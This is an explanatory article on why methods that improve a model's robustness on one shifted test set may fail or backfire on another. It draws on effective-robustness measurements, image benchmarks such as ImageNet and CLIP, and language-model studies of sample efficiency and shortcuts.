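# Why a method that makes a model more robust on one shifted test set can make it less robust on another

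## What robustness to a changed test set means and how it is measured

Robustness to distribution shift is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy on data that differ from its training data. Nearly all models lose some accuracy on such data, and researchers have proposed many remedies, including bigger models, more varied training data, artificially altered copies of the training images, and training rules that put extra weight on the cases a model gets wrong. The usual evidence for a remedy is a higher score on one or more test sets that differ from the training data. But a remedy that raises the score on one such test set sometimes leaves the score on another unchanged, or lowers it. Describing these changes precisely requires several definitions, including that of effective robustness, a measure whose results look odd at first.

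### Training, testing and three kinds of shift

Most of the models concerned are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and return a label, such as "heron" or "positive". They are trained on labelled examples. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the version of the model with the smallest average error on those examples. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons why ERM can fall short: the examples may be too few to represent their source, some labels may be wrong, and the model may be used on data from a different source.

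Researchers hold back some examples from the same source as the training data and test the trained model on them. The share it gets right is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share it gets right on examples from another source. A training set and one shifted test set form a train–test pair. For example, a model can be trained on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and tested on IMDb, a collection of whole reviews.

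Training and test data can differ in several ways, the simplest being a change in the inputs alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same.

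A change in label frequencies can lower a classifier's accuracy even if its error rate on each class stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumonia classifier trained on data from a period when the disease is rare and then used when it is common. Sick patients look the same in both periods. Suppose the classifier recognises 99% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones. Its accuracy is 98.7% when 1% of patients are sick, but 90.3% when 30% are.

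The third kind of shift affects the link between a cue and the label. The same survey uses the example of a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them, the model may learn to classify by the background instead of the bird. The background is then a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose 95% of the training pictures show a bird in front of its usual background. A model that uses only the background scores 95% ID, but 50% on a test set where half the birds appear in front of the other background.

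Average accuracy doesn't reveal this failure until the test set changes. Many researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where the model does worst. Here the subgroups are the four combinations of bird and background. The model that relies on the background gets every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even on the ID test set.

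This is a milder change than what *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls concept shift, in which p(y|x) itself changes and the same input should get a different label. Here, a gull in a field is still a waterbird, so a model that classified the image by the gull would be right before and after the shift, and training can aim for such a model.

### Sample efficiency and effective robustness

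*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's sample efficiency by the number of labelled ID examples it needs to reach a given ID accuracy. A model that reaches 85% after 200 labelled reviews is more sample-efficient than one that needs 1,000. Two models rarely have exactly the same ID accuracy, so Liu and colleagues train each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolate between the results. They also use these runs to estimate OOD accuracy at any chosen ID accuracy, so they can compare the models' robustness at equal ID accuracy.

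Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, explain why with a pair of made-up models. One scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, the other 90% ID and 76% OOD. A ranking by OOD accuracy puts the 90% model ahead by a point. Yet models that do better on the ID test set usually do better on the shifted one too, and ten extra points of ID accuracy have bought this model a single extra point OOD. ID accuracy confounds the comparison. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how a model does relative to ordinary models with the same ID accuracy, and call the difference effective robustness:

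effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

The function β is a curve through the scores of standard models, meaning models without any special robustness method. It gives the OOD accuracy that one would expect from a given ID accuracy. To fit it, researchers first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the standard models often lie close to a straight line:

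logit(expected OOD accuracy) = w × logit(ID accuracy) + b

Ordinary linear regression gives the slope w and the intercept b, and inverting the logit converts the line into a curve of accuracies. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero.

Suppose standard models with 90% ID accuracy reach 80% OOD accuracy, and those with 94% reach 84%. A new model scores 94% ID and 80% OOD. The curve fitted to the standard models predicts 84% OOD at that ID accuracy, so the new model's effective robustness is 80 − 84 = −4 points. Even so, replacing a 90% standard model with the new one would raise ID accuracy by four points without lowering OOD accuracy.

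The claim that a method hurts robustness can mean that OOD accuracy itself fell compared with the model before the change (an absolute loss), or that it fell relative to the curve (a loss of effective robustness). In the example, effective robustness falls by four points whichever standard model the new one replaces. OOD accuracy is unchanged if the new model replaces a standard model with 90% ID accuracy, but falls by four points if it replaces one with 94%. If the new model had scored 82% OOD, it would still be two points below the curve but would beat the 90% models by two. The larger language models that Liu and colleagues trained on SST-2 lose effective robustness on IMDb because their ID accuracy rises and their OOD accuracy does not.

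The reverse happens as well. Adversarial training means training on images with tiny alterations chosen to fool the model. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers trained this way on video, scoring each on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours. On one of their two video test sets these models stood 6.7 points above the curve on average. Their OOD accuracy, for models of one common design, was on average 8.5 points *lower* than without adversarial training. The method had cost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that the curve predicted something worse still. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful method has to improve both quantities. (They call the plain change in OOD accuracy "relative robustness", which is easy to misread, since it is the absolute gain or loss.)

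Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as the ID one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 13 models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with accompanying text. The shifted test set was a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet's, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it came from YFCC. This happens because a model scores lower on an ID test set that does not match its training data, so the curve predicts a lower OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy is higher than predicted.

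Shi and colleagues propose predicting OOD accuracy from several ID test sets at once, one for each training source. This removes much of the apparent advantage. On CIFAR-10.2, a test set of small images, ImageNet-trained models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points under the usual calculation and 0.6 points under the new one. The usual calculation works well enough for models with the same training set, but when training sets differ, a gain of a few points may come from how effective robustness is calculated.

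### Why the size of the drop misleads

Comparing models only by how far their scores fall from ID to OOD, without using the curve, can be misleading, as a benchmark for self-driving cars shows. The task is trajectory prediction, which means predicting where road users will go next from their recent movements and a map. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios in three ways, each time holding out an unusual part for testing: scenes crowded with irrelevant road users, scenes with high safety relevance, and scenes on atypical road layouts. It also used an ordinary random split for comparison.

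Navarro and colleagues note that "a weak predictor can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". The weakest of their five predictors, Naive, is a small network that receives only the car's own past path, with no map and no other traffic. In the crowded scenes, its error at the end of the predicted path rose from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, or 12%. The error of Wayformer, a much larger network, rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, or 21%. Measured by percentage increase in error, Naive is the more robust of the two, even though its error in the crowded scenes is nearly ten metres larger.

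Their answer is to keep two scores apart. Quality compares a model's errors with those of Naive on the same split. Stability compares a model's errors with the errors of the same design after training and testing on the random split. Both scores are ratios averaged over five error measures, with the reference at 1 and higher values better. Averaged over the three shifts, they come out as follows:

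| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Naive ranks last on quality and first on stability. Navarro and colleagues describe the two rankings as nearly inverse, and note that nothing in the definitions forces this. Naive is probably stable partly because the atypical road layouts in the test happen to be mostly long straight corridors, where a car's past path is a good guide to its future. Because the quality score is a single average of five measures, it also hides the fact that Wayformer, MTR and SceneTransformer, which predict positions far better than Naive, do worse on collision rate, the share of cases in which a predicted path comes too close to another road user.

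### Robustness of what, and to what

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that calling a machine learning model robust, as one might call a coffee machine robust, is too vague to test. They treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is what should stay stable, most often the model's accuracy in use. The modifier is what changes, for instance the source of the data. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is the largest change in the target that one will accept. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain, setting M to m changes T by no more than the tolerance.

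Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. Whether the model is robust can only be answered for a specific change and a specific tolerance, such as whether its accuracy stays within two points when the images come from other hospitals' X-ray machines. The answer may be different for a change in the patients' ages. They also reject specifying the domain as "any change whatever", because every model performs worse on some source of data. They treat methods for improving robustness in the same way. Varying the backgrounds of the training X-rays is good advice if someone expects images from machines that produce different backgrounds.

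Freiesleben and Grote's definition compares a model with its own accuracy on familiar data, so by itself it would count Naive as robust. To prevent this, they require decent accuracy on familiar data before considering whether a model is robust. Effective robustness addresses the problem by also comparing the model with a curve based on a group of standard models, which their definition does not include.

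This analysis suggests that robustness belongs to a particular combination of model, training set and test set, so a method that improves it on one shifted test set may not improve it on another. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language models, finding that improvements in OOD robustness are "highly dataset- and task-dependent". The stronger claim is that the effect can vary in sign as well as size, so that the same intervention raises effective robustness on one train–test pair and lowers it on another. A stable pattern across many test sets, in which a model's result on one predicted its results on the others, would be evidence against both claims.

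## The evidence for a general trend: image benchmarks where ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

Several large studies between 2020 and 2022 found that ID accuracy closely predicted OOD accuracy across hundreds or thousands of models, and that most methods for making models more robust left this relationship unchanged. Such a stable pattern would count against the idea that robustness is specific to a particular train–test pair. The main exceptions to the pattern were models that had seen few or no ID examples, which led some researchers to expect that a model needing less ID data would be more robust in general.

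### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest test of the pattern, with more than 3,000 models and five training sets. Two of the five, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, are standard benchmarks. FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images, and its shifted test images come from later years. iWildCam-WILDS contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and its shifted test set comes from cameras in new places. In YCB-Objects, the model estimates the position of objects in computer-generated images, and the shifted images have different lighting and textures.

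For each train–test pair, Miller and colleagues plotted every model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. They used the probit scale, a close relative of the logit. The probit of an accuracy p is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale most of the plots show a nearly straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for:

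| Training set | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
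| YCB-Objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, after training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS alone | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models lose accuracy on the shifted sets by an amount that their ID accuracy predicts. On a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fall on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a network's size or training time, or training it on as little as 1% of the images, moves it along that line.

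Miller and colleagues point out that where the trend holds, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for the shifted data. They add that finding a linear trend on one shifted test set makes it reasonable to expect one on similar shifts, since CIFAR-10 models follow linear trends on four different test sets of ordinary photographs.

They also list three exceptions. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The fit was also poor for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, including plain random noise, for which R² was 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images (roughly, the same pattern of correlation between pixels), R² rose to 0.93. The third exception is a version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and ID test images. Teney, Lin and colleagues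 (2023) later reported real data sets on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

Models that are pre-trained (trained on other data before the task's own training set) sometimes fall on a separate line. Models pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but fell on a different one for the wildlife images. Miller and colleagues suggest that models learn from ImageNet to recognise things from many camera angles, which would help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. Their formal conjecture therefore covers only models trained by ERM on the ID data, and only particular shifts.

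### Most robustness methods stayed on the line

Taori and colleagues' 2020 testbed contains 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Of the models, 86 use an intervention meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, data augmentation or a change to the network's design. The test conditions are either synthetic shifts, which alter existing images (for example, with blur or simulated snow), or natural shifts, which use new, unaltered images.

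Many interventions helped on synthetic shifts, but on natural shifts most of the models were on or near the curve for standard models. Taori and colleagues also measured the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic shifts and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. These results support a general trend among natural test sets, but they are poor evidence that robustness is general, since a method that helps with blur may do nothing for new photographs.

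More training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the curve, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Two networks used the same Google collection of 300 million images, but one was 1.1 points above the curve and the other was 0.23 points below. With the 1.1-point gain, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, some with only a thirty-second of the images, and found that this lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

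ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R fit the trend less well. ImageNet-A contains only images that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than that network score near chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. On it, one adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above the curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. Adversarial training also raised the model's OOD accuracy by 5.7 points, although it had lowered OOD accuracy on video.

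Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) for algorithms that learn from several sources of data to do well on an unseen one. When they implemented and tuned ERM carefully, it matched the best of these algorithms across seven collections of data sets. Scores on such benchmarks have since risen a lot, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) raises the possibility that the rise comes from stronger pre-training rather than better algorithms.

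### Why the points form a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes. For each pair of models, they measure the share of images that the weaker model classifies correctly and the stronger one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. In the ideal case, the stronger model correctly classifies every image that the weaker one does.

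Three such models might have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three get the easiest 60% of the images right, the two better models also get the next 10%, and only the best model gets the 10% after that. If the two 10% groups grow or shrink by the same factor in the shifted test set, the middle model's OOD accuracy stays halfway between those of the other two, and the three points lie on a line. If the three groups instead make up 50%, 40% and 0% of the shifted set, the OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

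So the argument needs a second condition, that the shift is mild. For Mania and Sra this means that no group of images, defined by which models get it right, changes its share of the test set too much. A group with share p in the original set must have a share between (1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂ in the shifted one. (The images that all the models get right, and those that all get wrong, are exempt, because changes there move every model up or down equally.) For ideally ordered models with ID accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, the middle model's distance from the line through the other two is then at most

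(δ₁ + δ₂) × (μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁) / (μ₃ − μ₁) + a small term that depends on ν₁ and ν₂

Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the measured values are δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. For the models in the example, these values give a maximum distance from the line of about 5.5 points. This limit depends as much on the models making similar mistakes as on the shift being mild. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a shift within the same limits could give them OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, with the middle model 16 points below the line.

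Whether a shift is mild in this sense depends on which models are compared. In the waterbird example, suppose one model classifies by the background and scores 95% ID, while another classifies by the bird and scores 90% on any background. The second model is right and the first wrong on 4.5% of the ID test images, but on 45% of a test set where half the backgrounds are unusual. This tenfold change is far from mild, and the model with the lower ID accuracy does much better OOD. If every model in the comparison had relied on the background, the calculation would not have included these images.

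Miller and colleagues offer another explanation, which accounts for the probit scale as well. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the probit of its ID accuracy is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the spread by γ and move the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The same calculation gives

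probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. Only the last term could scatter the points, and it is tiny in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. If α/γ is 0.75, for instance, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy gets about 77% OOD, and one with 97.7% gets about 93%.

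This is a toy model, but it suggests when to expect departures from the line. If the pre-training data contain information about the direction of the shift, θ is no longer independent of Δ, and the classifier can rise above the line. Mania and Sra also expected an exception for a model trained on very different data. They named CLIP, then a new image classifier, as the likely case, and guessed that it makes different mistakes from earlier models.

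### Models that see few or no ID examples

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with the written names of the classes, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tested it on the seven natural shifts used by Taori and colleagues. On average, the zero-shot models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets.

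This may be because a model trained on ImageNet can learn shortcuts that work only on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP hadn't been trained on it. To test the idea, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's internal features and trained a simple classifier on top of them with ImageNet's labelled images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. As they increased the number of labelled examples per class from one to 128, effective robustness declined gradually. They concluded that training as little as possible on the ID data seemed to give high effective robustness, but lower ID accuracy.

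The average combines gains and losses. Training on ImageNet raised accuracy noticeably on ImageNetV2, which was built by following ImageNet's own procedure. It lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and settings), 2.8 on a set of sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on the two video sets barely changed. Whether the extra training seems worthwhile therefore depends on the test set. The changes above are in OOD accuracy itself, so they don't depend on how one calculates effective robustness. The 75% figure is less secure because CLIP and the ImageNet models were trained on different data, and Shi and colleagues found the usual calculation unreliable in such cases.

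Later studies traced much of CLIP's advantage to its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), CLIP-style models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures followed roughly the same trend as ordinary classifiers trained on those pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also classes zero-shot models trained on the captioned ImageNet pictures as non-robust, and those trained on several large web collections as robust. Skipping the labelled ImageNet examples is therefore not enough to make a model robust. But the non-robust models were still trained on ImageNet's pictures, so these results don't separate the benefit of varied data from the benefit of avoiding ImageNet.

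CLIP's advantage did not extend to every kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except under natural shifts. Radford and colleagues had already found that CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is worse than a basic statistical classifier working on the raw pixels. They found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

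Results on question answering gave some support to the same expectation for language models. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. The ID data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the 15 other test sets ranged from news stories to medical articles. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

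Most of the models followed one trend. Architecture didn't affect effective robustness, size affected it little, and two training methods designed for robustness didn't improve it. Models that answered zero-shot were above the trend, as were models that learned in context, from a few worked examples given with the question and with no change to their parameters. When Awadalla and colleagues trained GPT-type models on SQuAD examples, raising the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 reduced effective robustness.

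Learning from few ID examples was not enough by itself to put a model above the trend, however. Models that learned from few examples and generated the answer in words, using their existing parameters, had higher OOD accuracy than the trend predicts, but those that added a new output layer to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage stayed close to it. The best model on SQuAD, which had trained on the full set, scored more than ten points higher ID than the best model that learned in context, but about the same OOD. The difference in effective robustness between the two therefore came almost entirely from ID accuracy.

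All of these figures are averages over the 15 test sets. Awadalla and colleagues found similar trends on most of the sets individually. On SearchQA, however, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, better SQuAD scores brought smaller gains, and zero-shot and in-context models, apart from some of the largest, were less robust than the trained ones. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD, then rose quickly.

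### Larger models and more pre-training text

The other hopeful result in language concerned shortcuts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, used challenge sets, which are sets of examples where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one task, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another. Training pairs that share most of their words usually have the label "implies". HANS is a challenge set of pairs that share most of their words but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". PAWS-QQP does the same for paraphrases, using pairs of questions with the same words in a different order and different meanings.

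Tu and colleagues compared BERT, a language model pre-trained on 16 gigabytes of text, with RoBERTa, which has the same design and about ten times as much text. Each comes in a base and a large size. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over five training runs:

| Model | HANS | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, without pre-training | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
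| RoBERTa base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

On HANS every step up helped. On PAWS-QQP only one of the four pre-trained models beat the model without pre-training, and by two points. (RoBERTa large varied a lot between runs on this set, so its exact place means little.)

Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to rare counterexamples in the training set. In 727 of its 393,000 pairs, every word of the second sentence appeared in the first, but the first did not imply the second. When they removed these and similar pairs, 6.4% of the data in all, most pre-trained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. The paraphrase data had 247 counterexamples, and the pattern was also harder to learn. Given about 12,000 examples from the challenge sets themselves, models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach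 90% on PAWS-QQP. Pre-training helped the models learn more from a few counterexamples, but how much this improved their results depended on the training set and the difficulty of the test.

More training on ID data can raise effective robustness. In the same experiments, BERT's ID accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until about the tenth. By contrast, more ID training lowered CLIP's effective robustness.

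### What a line through averages can hide

Accuracy on a whole shifted test set can rise almost perfectly in line with ID accuracy even when accuracy on part of the set falls. Suppose a better ID model raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on four fifths of a shifted test set and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 68% to 72%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this often happens on standard benchmarks. The researchers' method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for examples that break the trend. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for groups of examples that the models with the best ID accuracy tended to get wrong. The groups they found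 had recognisable content in common, which makes it less likely that the search had just collected random errors.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the trend appears, and that ERM does so well, because many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful. This agrees with Mania and Sra's analysis, in which the line depends on mild shifts. Their argument also weakens the advice to choose a model by its ID accuracy, since shortcuts are a main reason to worry about shifted data.

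Both papers re-examine the benchmarks, but the model comparisons that established the trend used models from 2022 or earlier. If those comparisons were repeated with the leading models of 2025 and 2026, it would be unclear what counts as ID, a problem Miller and colleagues had already noticed with pre-trained models. A model pre-trained on much of the web may have seen text or images resembling both test sets, and its developer may not disclose the training data. Nearly equal accuracy on the two test sets could then mean that the model handles new data well, or that neither test set was new to it.

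## Language models that learn from fewer examples: three tasks and fourteen datasets

Liu and colleagues found that language models that need fewer ID examples are not always more robust, although the results for CLIP and question answering had suggested they would be. They found this in both the first version of their paper, released in 2022, and the revised version, published in 2023 with partly different experiments. Changes that made a model more sample-efficient sometimes made it more robust, often made no difference to its robustness, and in some cases made it less robust.

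The rule is plausible because models learn shortcuts from ID training data. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" is a strong sign that the second sentence contradicts the first. This pattern is a quirk of the collection and may not hold elsewhere. A model can learn the shortcut from all of SNLI, but not from a training set without the word "cat".

### The tasks and the datasets

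In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI draws its sentences from many genres of speech and writing, SNLI from captions, and MedNLI from clinical text. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, and a third dataset contains Amazon reviews of films and television.

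In extractive question answering, the model must mark the part of a passage that answers a question. SQuAD and NaturalQuestions use passages from Wikipedia, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and BioASQ uses biomedical passages. The four SQuADShifts datasets repeat SQuAD's procedure with new passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Amazon reviews and Reddit. In total, there are three datasets for inference, three for sentiment and eight for question answering.

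| Task | Training sets | Shifted test sets | Train–test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | MNLI, SNLI | MNLI, SNLI, MedNLI, HANS | 6 |
| Sentiment | IMDb, SST-2 | IMDb, SST-2, Amazon | 4 |
| Question answering | SQuAD, NaturalQuestions | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, BioASQ, four SQuADShifts sets | 13 |

HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, is separate from the fourteen datasets. In half its pairs the first sentence implies the second, as the overlap suggests, and in the other half it does not. A model that relies only on overlap therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. HANS has two labels instead of three, so Liu and colleagues count both "contradicts" and "neither" as "does not imply".

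### Comparing models at equal ID accuracy

Liu and colleagues fine-tune each pre-trained model on training subsets of many sizes. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on labelled examples of the task. The best training settings, such as the size of each update, depend on the amount of data, so they repeat the search for settings at every subset size. For the inference task, they try every combination of three learning rates and two batch sizes, plus ten random draws from a wider grid. They keep the version with the best ID accuracy and test it on the shifted sets.

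Interpolating between the runs produces two curves for each model. One plots ID accuracy against the number of examples, to show sample efficiency. The other plots OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, to show effective robustness. Higher is better on both. This method compares two models' own curves directly, so it doesn't require a single curve fitted to a large group of standard models.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, BERT Base needs 50,000 MNLI examples to reach 79% in-distribution accuracy, while BERT Large needs only 10,000. When both models have reached that accuracy, they perform roughly equally well on SNLI, so BERT Large is no more robust in this example despite being much more sample-efficient.

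The 2022 version also defines a single number for the difference between two models, A and B. If g(x) is a model's OOD accuracy at ID accuracy x, and both models' curves cover the range from a to b, then

average robustness gap = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ₐᵇ [g_B(x) − g_A(x)] dx

The average gap is the area between the curves divided by the width of the range. Suppose model B is three points ahead of A at the low end and one point behind at the high end, and the gap changes steadily in between. The average gap is then one point in B's favour, even though A is the better choice for anyone with enough data to reach the high end. This matters for methods whose benefit shrinks as the training set grows.

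### Average results for three interventions

The published version covers three interventions: prompt-based fine-tuning, larger models and more pre-training text. Liu and colleagues found these effects on robustness, averaged over the shifted test sets for a task:

| Intervention | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Better, up to about 1,000 examples | Better, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
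| Larger BERT models | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pre-training text | Better | Better | Little change |

Standard fine-tuning adds a randomly initialised output layer to the pre-trained model. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the layer that the model used to predict words in pre-training, and presents the task as a word to be filled in. In an example for natural language inference from *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023), a template puts "Question:" between the two sentences and "Yes or No?" at the end, and the model answers by choosing one of the two words. No part of the model has to start from random values, which is useful when there are few labelled examples.

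Prompt-based fine-tuning made BERT Base more sample-efficient and more robust on average, but only when there were few training examples. With enough examples, the results were essentially the same as with standard fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also tested zero-shot prompting with BERT Base and a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both models' average OOD accuracy was on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, even though neither had trained on labelled ID examples. By contrast, zero-shot CLIP had been well above the trend for ImageNet models.

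Liu and colleagues compared five BERT models of different sizes, with between two and 24 layers. Larger models were more sample-efficient on every task, but average robustness increased with size only in sentiment analysis. Even there, BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base until ID accuracy on IMDb reached about 92%. They suggest that the largest model trains unreliably on fewer than 1,000 examples, which would lower the early part of its curve.

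The third intervention was pre-training on more text, tested with RoBERTa models pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. More text consistently improved sample efficiency. In the 2022 version, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens had little effect on the robustness of models trained on IMDb, and going to 1 billion had a larger effect. In question answering, average robustness hardly changed.

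None of the three interventions lowered average robustness on any of these tasks, but the averages alone don't show that a larger model or more pre-training text is always harmless.

### From short sentences to whole reviews

Liu and colleagues found a clear exception when they trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. Larger BERT models were more sample-efficient on this pair but less robust. They attribute this to the difference in length between the datasets. SST-2 examples are single sentences with 20 tokens on average, while IMDb reviews average about 270.

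Liu and colleagues found that many IMDb reviews begin with a few sentences that summarise the plot or give other information about the film, and these often don't reveal the reviewer's opinion. Reading only the start of a review therefore wouldn't solve the problem. A larger model learns to classify single sentences better, so its SST-2 accuracy rises, but this doesn't help it pick out and combine the relevant parts of a long review, so its IMDb accuracy stays the same.

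The published text states that larger models have lower OOD performance, then a few sentences later that their OOD performance is unchanged. These statements are consistent if the first compares models at equal ID accuracy, as the plots do. In that comparison, larger models have lower effective robustness. The second statement is about the models after training on all the data. In the 2022 version, BERT Base and BERT Large had nearly identical IMDb accuracy after training on the full SST-2 set, so there was no absolute loss.

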